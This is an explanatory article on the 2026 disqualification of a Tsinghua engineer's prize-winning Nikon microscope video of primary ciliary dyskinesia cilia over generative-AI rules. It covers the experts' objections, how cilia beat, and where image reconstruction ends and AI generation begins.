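# The disqualification of the 2026 Nikon Small World in Motion winner over generative AI

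## The contest, the winning video and Nikon's decision

On 9 October 2026, Nikon Instruments Inc., which sells microscopes and imaging systems, withdrew first place in its annual microscope video contest from Ning Xu, an optical engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xu's video had won 23 days earlier. According to its caption, it showed cilia, the hair-like structures on the surface of airway cells, beating abnormally in a child with a rare genetic disease. Nikon ruled that the video "did not comply with the competition rules regarding generative AI", meaning models that produce new images, video or text. Xu acknowledges using AI on the footage but denies that it generated the video, the cilia or their motion, according to *因违反生成式AI使用规定* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 that draws on the BBC. The runner-up, Nguyen Nam Nhat of Vietnam, now holds first place.

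Nikon Small World comprises two contests with separate judging and prizes. Xu entered the video contest, Small World in Motion, which accepts films and time-lapse sequences and was in its 16th year in 2026. The still-image contest was in its 52nd year. The ruling concerned only the video contest. Some coverage, such as TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026), mistakenly calls the award a photography prize, an easy mistake because Nikon's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes Nikon Small World as a "photographic competition". Nikon Corporation in Tokyo also runs the Nikon Film and Photo Contest, which is unrelated to this case.

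### How the contest works

Anyone over 18 may enter Small World in Motion, except people who work for Nikon, its agencies or affiliates, or for a competing maker of microscopes or cameras. Entrants may use any brand of light microscope and may submit up to three videos by 30 April. They keep the copyright, but Nikon asks winners for a signed affidavit and a release that lets it use their work in connection with the competition.

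Nikon picks an independent panel of four or five judges from imaging, science and science communication to rank the videos. Its own staff attend the judging, mainly to check that entries are eligible and comply with the rules, so enforcing the rules is largely the company's responsibility.

For 2026, Nikon (2026) named four judges and scheduled the judging for 2–4 June in San Diego:

- Joe Dragavon directs a light microscopy facility at the University of Colorado Boulder.
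- Quinten Geldhof designs exhibits at the Museum of Science in Boston, makes popular microscopy videos and took fifth place in the 2024 video contest.
- Corey S. Powell is a science writer and a former editor-in-chief of *Discover* and *American Scientist*.
- Meredith Sagolla directs the microscopy centre at Genentech, a biotechnology company.

Two of the four judges run microscopy facilities, so the panel had technical knowledge. But Nikon's biographies of the judges mention no work on cilia or lung disease, and the people who later objected to the footage were mostly specialists in those fields.

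The judges score entries on originality, informational content, technical proficiency and visual impact, according to Nikon's *Small World in Motion*. A judge could in principle assess all four from a finished video and its caption. None of the criteria expressly requires comparing the video with the raw recording, the data that the camera captured before any processing.

Nikon's *Competition Prizes* lists a first prize of $3,000, second to fifth prizes of $2,000, $1,000, $800 and $600, and $200 for an honourable mention, all paid as prepaid Visa cards. These sums are modest for a contest with this much press coverage, and Nikon also advertises "international media recognition" alongside the money.

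The 2026 contest drew 347 entrants from 40 countries, according to *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* (Mill, Manion, Dixon and colleagues, 2026). The figure may refer to videos rather than people. *Microscopic Universes Come Alive in Nikon's Small World in Motion Contest* (Andres, 2026) reports more than 340 video entries from 40 countries, and one person can account for several. Benedikt Pleyer of Germany, for example, appears three times in Nikon's gallery of the five winners and 26 honourable mentions, *2026 Small World in Motion Competition*.

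### The video as Nikon first presented it

Nikon's gallery page for the winning entry carried the caption *Abnormal beating of airway cilia from a child with Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia*. It listed Xu's affiliation as the Department of Precision Instrument at Tsinghua, the technique as "Diffractive Super-Resolution Microscopy", and the objective lens magnification as 100X. It did not mention AI or any processing.

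Cilia beat to move mucus along the airways. A single airway cell carries hundreds of them, each about six or seven thousandths of a millimetre long. In primary ciliary dyskinesia (PCD), a rare genetic disease, the cilia beat abnormally or not at all. Doctors diagnose it partly by watching how cilia move because, as Mill and colleagues point out, a cilium can look structurally normal even when it moves abnormally. A film of a patient's cilia is therefore close to clinical evidence, unlike the film of a sea slug that also earned a place in the 2026 gallery.

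Super-resolution microscopy is a family of optical methods that show detail finer than an ordinary light microscope can resolve. In an ordinary microscope, light spreads as it passes through the lens, so two points closer together than roughly 200 nanometres blur into one, however strong the magnification. Many super-resolution methods compute the final picture from a series of measurements. The 100X on Nikon's page describes only the objective, the lens nearest the specimen, so viewers can't use it to work out how large anything on the screen is. They need a scale bar, a line of stated length laid over the picture, and Xu's video at first had none.

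Microscopists routinely add false colour to greyscale recordings to tell structures apart. Mill and colleagues, who were among the video's critics, call this "normal and expected" in this competition and note that every entry undergoes some processing. The bright colours in Xu's video were therefore not in themselves evidence of wrongdoing.

Nikon promoted the video as a medical observation as well as a beautiful one. It wrote in the headline of its announcement that the winner "Captures Abnormal Movement of Airway Cilia in a Child", and below that it presented the video as a demonstration of how advanced microscopy can help diagnose "diseases defined by movement". Xu spoke more generally, telling viewers that beating cilia show that "something beautiful and important is happening inside us".

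### From the announcement to the ruling

Nikon announced the winner on 16 September. *Astonishing footage of abnormal cell movement in lungs* (Finlay and Reck, 2026), a CNN report published the same day, introduced the entry as a "stunning video" of cell movement in a child with a rare disorder. The Colorado broadcaster KRDO also carried the report, and the *New York Times* and newspapers in other countries showed the video.

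Public doubts followed within two days. *Sign the open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* (2026), the form used to collect signatures for a later open letter, dates the microscopy community's concerns to 18 September. Robert Hirst, who leads a PCD diagnostic centre in Leicester and has diagnosed patients for 20 years, told *The Scientist* that he was the first to say publicly, in a LinkedIn post, that AI had generated the video (Khedkar, 2026, *Nikon Disqualifies Winning Video Over AI Use After Weeks of Controversy*). Other researchers then objected to the scale and biology of what they saw. Nikon and Xu both maintained at this stage that AI had only enhanced microscope data, which in their view the rules allowed.

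Nikon nevertheless began to change how it presented the entry. It had added a scale bar to the video by 24 September and rewrote the caption before 6 October. According to Khedkar, the new caption called the video a "rendition". Mill and colleagues read it as an acknowledgement that some structures came from post-processing, meaning changes made to a recording after the microscope captured it. The first version of the page had not distinguished the entry from plain footage. The words "from a child" were still on the page when the critics wrote to Nikon.

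TechRadar's *Nikon says it's 'carefully re-reviewing' prize-winning microscope video amid AI allegations* reported on 1 October that Nikon was reviewing the entry again. The video had been on public display as the winner for just over two weeks.

The open letter is dated 6 October. Its first signatory is Pleasantine Mill, who co-directs a centre for rare respiratory diseases at the University of Edinburgh. Hirst and other researchers also signed, as did heads of PCD charities in the United States, Britain and Australia. Among other things, the signatories asked for the greyscale sequence, the reconstructed footage before AI turned it into the coloured video. Two days later, the user pleasantine (2026) posted *Please sign and share*, an appeal for more signatures, on FocalPlane, a microscopy site that belongs to the publisher The Company of Biologists.

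The letter's organisers planned to collect names until noon on 12 October, but Nikon ruled on the 9th. The letter cannot have prompted the second review, which was already under way and which the signatories welcomed. It may have sped up the result, but Nikon did not mention it in its statement.

### What Nikon decided

In its statement of 9 October, Nikon said it had re-evaluated the video and "supporting materials", consulted members of the judging panel, and concluded that the entry broke the competition's rules on generative AI. Nikon did not identify the AI tool, specify which parts of the picture were the problem, or describe what the supporting materials contained. A spokesperson told Khedkar that the additional review had involved both Xu and the judges, but declined to discuss the checks in any detail.

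Nikon said it had considered only whether the video was eligible under the competition's rules, and asked readers not to take the outcome as a judgment of Xu's "professional reputation, scientific contributions, or intent". It therefore made no finding of fraud and did not determine whether Xu misunderstood the rules or knowingly broke them. Xu has said he believed that his use of AI complied. Nikon added that the case had shown a need to revisit the rules and evaluation procedures of both Small World contests.

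After Nikon disqualified Xu's video, the other four winners each moved up one place and an honourable mention took fifth.

| New place | Place on 16 September | Entrant | Subject of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2nd | Nguyen Nam Nhat, Chu Se, Vietnam | A roundworm and *Dileptus*, a single-celled organism |
| 2nd | 3rd | Benedikt Pleyer, Kirchberg, Germany | Jellyfish larvae in water droplets |
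| 3rd | 4th | Andrew Moore, Janelia Research Campus, United States | Neighbouring cells dividing in step |
| 4th | 5th | Patrick Hickey, Hypha Research, Edinburgh | Mitochondria and chloroplasts in leaf cells |
| 5th | Honourable mention | Igor Adameyko, Medical University of Vienna | A sea slug on the move |

Nguyen filmed the new winner through a 40X objective with differential interference contrast, an optical technique that makes transparent specimens stand out in relief without dye. On the published prize scale, the promotion is worth an extra $1,000 to Nguyen and $400 to Adameyko. Nikon gave no reason for choosing Adameyko's sea slug video from the 26 honourable mentions, which the gallery lists by surname, not rank. Nikon also did not mention the prize money, so it is unclear whether Xu had already received the first prize or has to return it.

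Researchers who had questioned the video welcomed the result. Christophe Leterrier, a neuroscientist in Marseille and a former member of the Nikon Small World jury, told Khedkar that "Nikon did the right thing". Melanie White, a cell biologist at the University of Queensland, was glad the company had investigated. Xu had not answered the magazine's requests for comment when the article appeared. IT之家 repeated his denial in a report published in China the next day, which included no statement from Tsinghua. TechSpot reported that Xu's LinkedIn post explaining his use of AI was no longer online by 12 October.

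Press accounts of the ruling sometimes go further than Nikon did. TechSpot wrote that Xu lost the title after his entry "was determined to have been created using AI". Nikon determined only that the video broke the rules on generative AI. That finding would apply equally to a wholly synthetic video and to a real recording of beating cilia to which AI had added things the microscope did not record. IT之家 kept closer to Nikon's statement, and its headline attributed the disqualification to a breach of the rules on using generative AI. Hirst holds that the video was AI-generated, and said so again after the decision, but this is his own reading of the footage. Xu disputes it, and Nikon has neither endorsed nor rejected it.

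## What experts saw in the footage

Hirst's reading, like most of the other objections, is based on comparing the footage with the airway cells of real patients. These objections are hard to follow without knowing what those cells look like, how healthy cilia beat and how PCD disturbs the beat.

### How airway cilia look and beat

Ciliated cells form a tightly packed sheet along the airway. Mill and colleagues describe them as columnar, with a narrow base that holds the nucleus (the compartment containing the cell's DNA) and a broad top where the cilia grow. By their figures, the nucleus is about 8 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and a cilium 6 to 7. The whole cell is roughly 20 micrometres tall and 7 across at the top. A side view of the airway lining therefore shows a row of narrow cells topped with short cilia, while a view from above shows the cell tops, with the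 nuclei several micrometres further down and out of focus.

*Watching Flagella (or Cilia) in Motion* (Christoph, 2026) explains that protein machinery inside a cilium makes it beat like a whip. Nine pairs of hollow tubes run the length of the cilium around two central ones. Motor proteins called dyneins reach from each pair to the next and push it along. Links between the pairs keep them from sliding far, so the cilium bends instead.

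In the power stroke of each beat, the cilium stays almost straight as it swings through the fluid, and its tip pushes the mucus above. In the recovery stroke, it curls and returns close to the cell surface, where it drags little fluid back. If it moved the same way in both directions, it would carry nothing along. Healthy human airway cilia beat about 10 to 15 times a second at body temperature, each slightly out of step with its neighbour, so that waves travel across the sheet of cilia.

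### How PCD changes the motion

Faults in any of more than 50 genes can cause PCD, and the motion depends partly on which gene is at fault. Researchers have matched beat patterns to genes and to structural defects, according to *Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia*, a clinical review. Some well-known examples:

| Gene | What the gene supplies | Typical motion | Appearance under an electron microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
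| *DNAH5*, *DNAI1* | Outer row of dynein motors | Still, or a slow, stiff flicker | Outer motors missing |
| *CCDC39*, *CCDC40* | Proteins that space the inner motors and links | Stiff, with little bending | Inner motors missing, tubes out of place |
| *RSPH4A*, *RSPH1* | Spokes between the outer tubes and the central pair | Circling, or stiff | Often normal, with faults in some slices |
| *DNAH11* | One of the outer motor proteins | Often fast, but with a shallow bend | Normal |

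Structure can look normal because an electron microscope shows thin slices of dead, chemically fixed tissue. A motor protein may be in the right place in such a slice even if it didn't work in the living cell. Up to about 30% of patients have cilia that look normal in this test. Christoph similarly points out that still electron micrographs can't show whether flagella, the tail-like appendages of swimming cells, rotate or whip.

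The phrase "abnormal beating" in Nikon's caption could describe cilia that barely move, move in circles, or beat quickly without bending far enough. The caption didn't name a gene, so viewers didn't know which of these to expect.

### How clinics film cilia

Clinics use high-speed video microscopy to see how cilia move. A doctor brushes or scrapes cells from inside the nose or from a bronchus, a large airway of the lung, and a laboratory films them and replays the film slowly. *Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* also describes growing the cells in culture with their tops exposed to air before filming. Infection can disturb healthy cilia too, and regrowing the cells helps to distinguish that temporary damage from an inherited fault.

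*Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia in a Portuguese Bronchiectasis Outpatient Clinic* describes how one laboratory kept the cells at 37 °C until analysis, chose intact clusters free of mucus, and filmed them through a 40X interference contrast lens at 300 to 400 frames per second. Temperature matters because it affects how fast cilia beat. Reula, Pitarch-Fabregat and colleagues (2021) studied this effect, along with that of time, in *High-Speed Video Microscopy for Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia Diagnosis*.

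The Portuguese team calculated beat frequency by counting the frames in ten complete beats. If ten beats take 250 frames at 300 frames per second, they last 0.83 seconds, and the cilia beat 12 times a second. An ordinary video camera at 30 frames per second would catch only two or three frames of each beat, too few to follow its shape.

Beat frequency is an objective measure and beat pattern a subjective one, according to *Cilia Dynamics in Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* (Rosario-Ortiz, Muñiz-Hernández and colleagues, 2026). Researchers filmed the cilia of a patient and her parents for *Characterization of a DRC1 null variant associated with primary ciliary dyskinesia*. They counted coordinated back-and-forth beating along the whole edge of the tissue as normal and sorted abnormal beating into eight patterns.

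Doctors have disagreed about how far to rely on the films for diagnosis. *Respiratory Distress in the Newborn with Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia* warns that, without common standards for reading them, laboratories risk false positives and false negatives. It cites older advice from the American Thoracic Society against using high-speed video alone for diagnosis. European specialists have been more favourable. Bricmont, Alexandru and colleagues (2021), in *Ciliary Videomicroscopy*, discuss the method's recognition as a confirmatory test. The American and European societies have since issued a joint guideline. Diagnosis still relies on several tests, according to Harman, Horani and Shoemark (2026), in *The Diagnosis of Primary Ciliary Dyskinesia*. Amjad Horani also backed the open letter to Nikon.

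A specialist watching a film of cilia makes a trained judgement, which other tests can support or correct. People who watched Xu's video had no other tests to rely on, no frame rate and, at first, no scale.

### Cell shape

Mill and colleagues object that the cells in the video are not columnar. They report that cilia experts and former judges of the contest couldn't tell whether the video showed patient tissue, lab-grown cells or one cell copied across the picture. pleasantine, writing for the letter's organisers, also lists cell architecture among the features that would "discombobulate even those who image airway cilia every day".

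Cell shape alone is fairly weak evidence. Brushing tears cells loose from the sheet, and loose cells can round up. Cells in culture can grow flatter than cells in the body, and no cell looks like a column from directly above. Copied cells would be much stronger evidence, because neither a lens nor a dye can repeat a cell across a field. But the letter mentions copying as one of three things viewers thought they might be seeing, and its signatories did not publish a comparison of matching cells.

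### Cilia against nuclei

The most specific objection in the letter concerns proportion. According to Mill and colleagues, the cilia in the video appear ten times longer than the apparent nuclei. Their own figures for real tissue give a very different ratio:

- The shortest cilium beside the longest nucleus gives 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6.
- The longest cilium beside the shortest nucleus gives 7 ÷ 8, or about 0.9.

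A ratio of 10 is therefore about 11 to 17 times too large. If the nuclei in the video were of normal size, the cilia would be 80 to 100 micrometres long, four or five times the height of the cell beneath them. If the cilia were of normal length, the nuclei would be 0.6 to 0.7 micrometres long, smaller than many bacteria.

This check needs no scale bar, because enlarging or cropping a picture changes both lengths equally. Playback speed doesn't affect it either. The angle of view can't explain the proportions, because a cilium that leans towards the camera looks shorter than it is, which would lower the ratio. A microscope focused on a very thin layer might show only the tip of a nucleus and make it look small, but it is unlikely to do so for every nucleus in the field.

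"Ten times" is the signatories' estimate, and they did not publish frame-by-frame measurements with it. But even if the ratio were only 3, it would still be more than three times too large.

So the video can accurately depict airway tissue only if the blue shapes represent something other than nuclei.

### The blue "nuclei"

Biologists often stain DNA with DAPI or Hoechst, dyes that glow blue under ultraviolet light. Mill and colleagues argue that experts and lay viewers will therefore assume that blue shapes inside cells are nuclei. In a film of stained cells, that assumption would be sound because the blue shows where the dye has bound to DNA.

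Xu's colours had a different origin. In the LinkedIn post that TechSpot quotes, Xu described using AI to "distinguish and visualize features" in greyscale images the team had already reconstructed. On that account, a blue shape marks something the software set apart from its surroundings, and the colour does not indicate DNA. Someone colouring a greyscale film in good faith could have chosen blue without thinking of DAPI.

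Basal bodies are also about the right size. Every cilium grows from one of these anchors, which are roughly half a micrometre long and sit just under the cell surface. A row of small blue spots there would be biologically reasonable if a caption identified them, but Nikon's original caption didn't identify any of the colours. Xu has said that the regions beneath the cilia were rendered mainly for visual presentation, which gives viewers no reason to read the spots as basal bodies either. The choice of blue is misleading, but the shapes count against the picture because of their size, not their colour.

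### The field of view and the missing scale bar

pleasantine also names the size of the field of view as a puzzle. Nikon listed a 100X objective, and a rough calculation shows how much tissue such a lens can fit into the picture. Suppose that the camera had a sensor 13 millimetres wide. This is an assumption, though a typical one for a scientific camera, as Nikon did not name the model. With no other lens changing the magnification, the width of the scene is 13 millimetres ÷ 100, or 130 micrometres.

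About 18 cells, each 7 micrometres wide, would fit across that field in a side view. Cell widths vary, and a range of 5 to 10 micrometres would give 13 to 26 cells. Seen from above in widescreen, the field would measure about 130 by 73 micrometres and hold roughly 190 cell tops. A single cilium would span about a twentieth of the picture's width.

A count well below these numbers would prove little, because Xu or Nikon may have cropped the picture, leaving fewer and larger cells on the screen. A much higher count would be harder to explain. Even a large research microscope usually delivers an image no more than about 25 millimetres across to its camera port, which at 100X corresponds to 250 micrometres of tissue, or some 35 cells in a row. To show many more, someone would have to use a lens that reduces the image, stitch several recordings together or add cells that the microscope did not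 record. Neither pleasantine nor the open letter gives a cell count, so the complaint about the field of view remains an impression. Unlike the comparison of cilia with nuclei, it also depends on equipment that outsiders can only guess at.

Mill and colleagues also object that the scale bar came late. Having it earlier would have removed much of the guesswork. Viewers can check the bar against the cilia, because a bar marked 10 micrometres should be about one and a half times as long as a cilium.

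A short caption can give a film's scale and timing. Christoph's captions for films of swimming bacteria give the area on screen, 33.3 by 8.8 micrometres in one case, and the time between frames, 10 milliseconds. But the electron micrograph that opens the same article has the note "No scale given". The missing scale bar made Xu's video harder to check, but people leave scale bars off genuine images too, so its absence was not a sign that AI had generated the video.

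### Structures that appear and vanish

Edward Phelps, an associate professor at the University of Florida, objected on LinkedIn that, between frames, "purple structures pop in and out of existence" and green cilia "appear from nowhere and do not match the known size". Slashdot's *Researcher, Dartmouth Professor and Provost Face Accusations of Secretly Using AI* (2026) reproduces the comments from the photography site PetaPixel.

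Real cells don't behave like this. A cilium takes hours to grow and stays attached to its cell while it beats. However, microscopy can sometimes produce similar effects in recordings of real cells. A 100X lens typically keeps a layer less than a micrometre thick in focus, so a cilium that swings out of the layer can fade and return. Debris can drift through the view. If a super-resolution method combines several exposures into each frame, anything that moves between exposures can leave a ghost image or a gap.

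These explanations don't cover every way a cilium could disappear. When a cilium seen from the side swings out of focus, its tip should fade first while its base stays in place. One that disappears from base to tip and returns elsewhere isn't just out of focus. Phelps doesn't distinguish between the two cases or give frame numbers in the short comments.

TechSpot calls such changes "classic indications" of AI-generated video. Video generators have trouble keeping small objects consistent from one frame to the next, but AI that recolours a real film can have the same trouble. If the software treats a faint shape as a separate structure in one frame and as background in the next, a purple object will appear and disappear even though the underlying recording is genuine.

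### Motion unlike that of patients

Hirst made the broadest objection, telling Khedkar that the cilia "look nothing like those from PCD patients" and listing what a diagnostician examines: speed, structure, waveform (the shape a cilium traces during a beat), length, and the size and shape of the cell. In Khedkar's article, Hirst doesn't specify which of these were wrong. Mill and colleagues also say that the video misrepresents how affected cilia move, but don't describe the error. TechRadar reported more loosely that critics had cited "unusual movements in the cells".

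Speed is the easiest of these features to misjudge. A film shot at 300 frames per second and played at 30 runs ten times slower than life, so cilia that beat 12 times a second seem to beat about once a second. Too low a frame rate can also mislead. If a camera films the same cilia at 10 frames a second, each frame shows a later point in a different beat, and on playback the cilia falsely appear to beat twice a second. Mill and colleagues asked Nikon for the recording and playback frame rates, and whether anyone had treated the sample with a drug, which could also change the beat.

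Waveform is more reliable evidence because slow playback preserves it, as long as the camera took enough frames. The variety of PCD is only a partial defence of the footage. A rare gene might produce a pattern that most doctors have never seen, but a diagnostician as experienced as Hirst is unlikely to find any of the common patterns wholly unfamiliar.

The letter also says that the video exaggerates how clearly current microscopes can capture ciliary motion. Fast cilia are hard to record sharply because they move during the exposure. If the tip of a healthy cilium travels 7 micrometres each way, 12 times a second, its average speed is about 170 micrometres a second. In an exposure of one three-hundredth of a second, it moves more than half a micrometre. That is nearly three times the 200 nanometres that an ordinary light microscope can resolve, so the tip blurs before super-resolution can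 help. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but collects less light, and combining several exposures gives the cilium more time to move. Crisp detail on a fast cilium therefore needs an explanation, but it may not on nearly motionless PCD cilia, which would be much easier to record sharply.

That experience makes Hirst well qualified to judge whether cilia look like those of patients. Hirst's judgement is less direct evidence that AI generated the video, since heavy processing could also make a real patient's cilia unrecognisable.

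### An unfaithful picture or a wholly generated one

Impossible proportions would show that something other than the microscope shaped part of the picture, but not how much of it. If AI had added colour to a genuine recording of beating cilia and filled in the area beneath them, the finished video could have tiny nuclei, oddly shaped cells and flickering purple structures even though the cilia were real. A video that AI generated from a written description could have the same faults. The number of faults doesn't show which of these happened, because a single AI rendering step could have caused all of them.

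Xu says that AI generated neither the cilia nor their motion, which could be true even if the tissue below them contains errors. His claim would be much harder to believe if the cilia come from nowhere or beat in a way not seen in any patient. Phelps's remark about the green cilia and Hirst's about their movement therefore bear most directly on Xu's denial, but they are among the objections with the least published detail.

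The letter's organisers were slightly more cautious than Hirst. According to pleasantine, many of them thought the evidence strongly indicated that generative AI had produced the video "in whole or in large part". The watermark that a doctoral student reported finding is evidence of AI use that doesn't depend on anatomy.

Comparing the coloured video with the greyscale sequence would be a more direct test. If Xu's account is right, each cilium in the coloured video should appear in the greyscale sequence with the same base, length and timing. Any cilium without a match there would be an addition from the AI rendering. If every cilium matched, the only remaining question would be whether the greyscale sequence was faithful to the raw recording.

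## Where image processing ends and generation begins

Xu's defence is that AI was used late in making the video, after the microscope had recorded the cilia and software had reconstructed the recording, when greyscale images were turned into a coloured film.

### Xu's account of the AI step

In a LinkedIn post reported by TechSpot, Xu said he had used AI only in post-processing, to "distinguish and visualize features" in the reconstructed greyscale images, and denied that it had generated the video, the cilia or their movement. *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* cites an interview on Nikon's website in which he said the regions beneath the cilia were "rendered", mainly for visual presentation. According to the letter, he also named the greyscale sequence as the appropriate reference for the ciliary motion.

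That last point is sensible because the greyscale sequence is closer to what the microscope recorded. It also implies that the coloured version isn't the best guide to how the cilia moved, even though Nikon had promoted the video for that movement.

Nikon at first accepted Xu's account. In a statement that Khedkar quotes, it described AI as a tool for enhancing microscope data, "not for image generation from scratch". This wording doesn't cover a real recording to which AI has added things the microscope never captured.

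The word "rendered" is also ambiguous. In computer graphics, to render is to produce a picture from data or from a model of a scene, and at least two kinds of software could do that with a greyscale film of cilia. One kind sorts the pixels into categories and gives each category a colour, leaving every shape where it was. Another kind, an image generator, draws a new picture using the greyscale frame as a guide. The new picture may match the frame closely, but usually nothing guarantees that it will. In the quoted remarks, Xu doesn't name the software, and a person could honestly describe either process as visualising features.

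### From the specimen to a greyscale sequence

Xu's published research suggests what the earlier steps might have involved. The review *Advances in Imaging Techniques for Mammalian/Human Ciliated Cell's Cilia* explains that ordinary optics can't show the finest structures in cilia. Most super-resolution methods that can show them are slow, but Xu has worked on a faster kind, which scans a specimen with small, specially shaped spots of light.

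*Mechanical-scan-free multicolor super-resolution imaging with diffractive spot array illumination* (Xu, Bohndiek and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, which worked with fluorescent dyes and needed about 50 milliseconds for each pattern of light. A cilium that beats 19 times a second completes almost a whole beat in that time.

In *Fast label-free point-scanning super-resolution imaging for endoscopy*, Xu, Williams and colleagues (2025) replaced the slow component and tested the new system on a resolution chart and dyed cells. In a revised and retitled version, they used it to film living human cilia without dye. The paper doesn't mention the contest video, and the team filmed the cilia through a 20X objective, whereas Nikon listed 100X for Xu's entry. The paper therefore indicates the kind of method Xu uses, but it isn't a record of how he made the video.

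To capture an image, the microscope first passes green light through a diffractive optical element, a glass plate etched with microscopic steps. The plate splits the beam into a grid of 25 spots, each 224 nanometres wide, compared with the 360 nanometres the same lens would normally produce. An array of tiny mirrors then moves the grid through 25 positions, 87 nanometres apart, and the camera takes a 143-microsecond exposure at each. A full scan takes 3.58 milliseconds, which gives 279 finished images a second.

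Because the cells contain no dye, the camera records only how the specimen scatters light. It captures the position, strength and timing of that signal but loses depth, because the image is a flat projection. It captures no chemical information, so viewers can't identify a nucleus by its DNA, as they could if the DNA were stained.

Reconstruction turns the 25 exposures into one image. The software subtracts the background, corrects for uneven lighting, aligns the exposures and puts each measured brightness where the spot of light had been. Xu and colleagues state that this step involved no "learning-based restoration, or synthesis of unmeasured structure", meaning that no AI filled in missing detail in the paper's images.

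Even so, the reconstruction assumes that the specimen barely changes during a scan, and beating cilia do not fully meet that assumption. In the 20 cilia that the team tracked, the median beat frequency was 19 per second, the tip travelled 4.94 micrometres, and the power stroke took up 34% of the cycle. The power stroke therefore lasted about 18 milliseconds, and the tip moved roughly a micrometre during each scan, so each of the 25 exposures caught it in a different place. The team describes each image as an average over the scan rather than an instant. Ordinary computation can thus smear or displace a real structure without any AI.

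Physicists check a reconstruction by imaging something whose true form they already know. In the same paper, Xu and colleagues did this with a chart of fine lines and could still measure contrast between lines 253 nanometres apart. A cilium is about 250 nanometres thick, so in these images it should look like a plain thread, because the pairs of tubes inside it are far too small to see.

Noise removal comes next, and its side effects depend on the method. In the first version of the paper, the team averaged raw frames in groups of 200, which reduces random noise by a factor of about 14, the square root of 200. Averaging works well on a still object, but averaging 200 finished images of beating cilia would blur nearly 14 beats together. For the cilia, the team instead smoothed each image slightly, mixing every pixel with its close neighbours. Smoothing blurs fine detail but can't introduce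 a new object. The team says it didn't test the effect of this filter separately.

### From greyscale to colour

To measure or colour a structure, software first has to mark it out, a step called segmentation. Xu and colleagues measured how much each pixel's brightness varied over time and marked the pixel as part of an active group of cilia if the variation exceeded the background level by three standard deviations. If the background averaged 10 units with a standard deviation of 2, for example, the threshold would be 16.

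Segmentation discards information, since a pixel that varies by 15.9 units and one that barely varies both end up outside the marked area. It also adds a claim about what belongs together. This rule detects movement, so it would mark beating cilia and mostly leave out the cells beneath them, which don't beat. If Xu marked the structures in the contest video the same way, the lower part of the picture must have come from another step.

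False colour is usually harmless by comparison. If every shade of grey has its own colour, anyone with the colour key can recover the original picture. Colour can also show a measurement, as when Xu and colleagues draw the power stroke in red and the recovery stroke in blue. In one of their diagrams, they add a smooth grey curve through the measured positions of a cilium's tip. The camera recorded only the points, so the curve between them is a drawing, which they label "a visual guide" in the caption.

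The published method ends with measurements and diagrams. The AI rendering that Xu describes for the contest video would be a further step, and the paper doesn't describe a similar one.

### Why a recording can't settle every detail

A short equation shows why some details in a processed image are better supported than others. Microscopists often describe a recording as

y = Hx + n

where x is the specimen, written as a list of brightness values, H is what the microscope does to the light, mainly blurring it, n is random noise, and y is what the camera records. To reconstruct an image is to work backwards from y to an estimate of x.

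Some patterns in a specimen are lost on the way through the microscope. If H represents the microscope's effect and z is one of these patterns, then Hz = 0. It follows that H(x + z) = Hx + Hz = Hx, so the specimens x and x + z give the same recording, apart from noise. No program can tell them apart from the recording alone, because the difference between them never reached the camera. To choose between them, a program needs a prior assumption about what specimens usually look like. A programmer can specify this assumption, for instance as a preference for smooth images, or an AI model can learn it from its training images.

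If two neighbouring points are so close together that the camera records only their combined brightness, a recorded value of 10 could come from 5 and 5 or from 9 and 1. These two specimens differ by +4 at one point and −4 at the other, which adds up to zero, so the recording is the same for both. A program designed to produce smooth images will return 5 and 5, while one trained on pictures in which a bright point usually has a faint neighbour may return 9 and 1.

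Another measurement can settle the question. Suppose that the microscope now lights the left-hand point twice as strongly as the right-hand one:

| Left point | Right point | First reading (left + right) | Second reading (2 × left + right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

The second reading distinguishes between specimens that the first could not. Xu's moving spots help in the same way because they light neighbouring points in different proportions at each position. This kind of super-resolution gets its extra detail from additional measurements.

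Noise makes the left-hand value harder to recover when the two exposures are similar. If the second exposure lit the left-hand point only 10% more strongly, the readings for the first two specimens would be 10.5 and 10.9. The software would find the left-hand value by subtracting the first reading from the second and dividing by 0.1, so an error of 0.2 in one reading would change the answer by 2. The measurements would still be evidence for one specimen over the other, but only weak evidence. In practice, a recording determines some details precisely, some only roughly and some not at all.

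### Three kinds of content

This suggests sorting what appears in a processed image into three classes.

- **Recolouring** changes how recorded values look. The shapes stay the same, and someone who knows the colour scheme can undo it.
- **Reconstruction held to the measurements** produces details that the recording supports. If the software puts its estimate back through H, it gets y again, give or take the noise, and the details stay much the same under any reasonable prior assumption.
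- **Unconstrained content** consists of details that someone could change or remove without making the image fit the recording any worse.

Classifying individual details makes more sense than classifying whole images. In the example of the two points, the total of 10 is reconstructed from the measurements, but the measurements don't constrain its split into 9 and 1, even though both appear in the same picture. So an image can agree with every measurement and still contain details that came entirely from the software's assumptions.

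An image can also contradict the recording. For example, values of 9 and 5 would add up to 14 when the recorded total is 10. This failure is easier to catch, provided the critic has the recording.

### A learned noise remover

Many laboratories use AI to remove noise from images. Developers typically train a program on pairs of images, one noisy and one clean, until it can predict the clean version from the noisy one. Its output then depends on both what the camera recorded and the patterns it learned in training.

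Another experiment by Xu and colleagues gives realistic numbers to illustrate what can go wrong. They treated five dishes of cells with Dynarrestin, a drug that blocks the dynein motors, and compared them with five untreated dishes. The average beat frequency fell from 19.2 to 6.6 per second, and the average stroke from 4.8 to 2.3 micrometres. They took these measurements without a learned noise remover.

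Now imagine a program trained only on healthy cilia with strokes of about 4.8 micrometres, which receives a noisy film of a cilium whose true stroke is 2.3. Suppose that it behaves like a simple statistical estimator and takes an average of the expected and measured values, trusting each according to how uncertain it is. The result depends heavily on the noise:

| Uncertainty of the measurement, relative to the spread among healthy cilia | Stroke in the cleaned film |
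|---|---|
| One third as large | 2.55 micrometres |
| Equal | 3.55 micrometres |
| Twice as large | 4.3 micrometres |

The program hardly changes the stroke in a clear recording, but in a poor one it makes an impaired cilium look almost healthy. This happens even when the program works correctly, because averaging in this way gives the smallest typical error on cilia like those in its training data. But a doctor looking for PCD is looking for cilia that differ from those. Researchers call this kind of plausible but false detail hallucination. A real network is more complicated than a weighted average and may also add or delete fine structures, but it has the same bias towards what was common in its training data.

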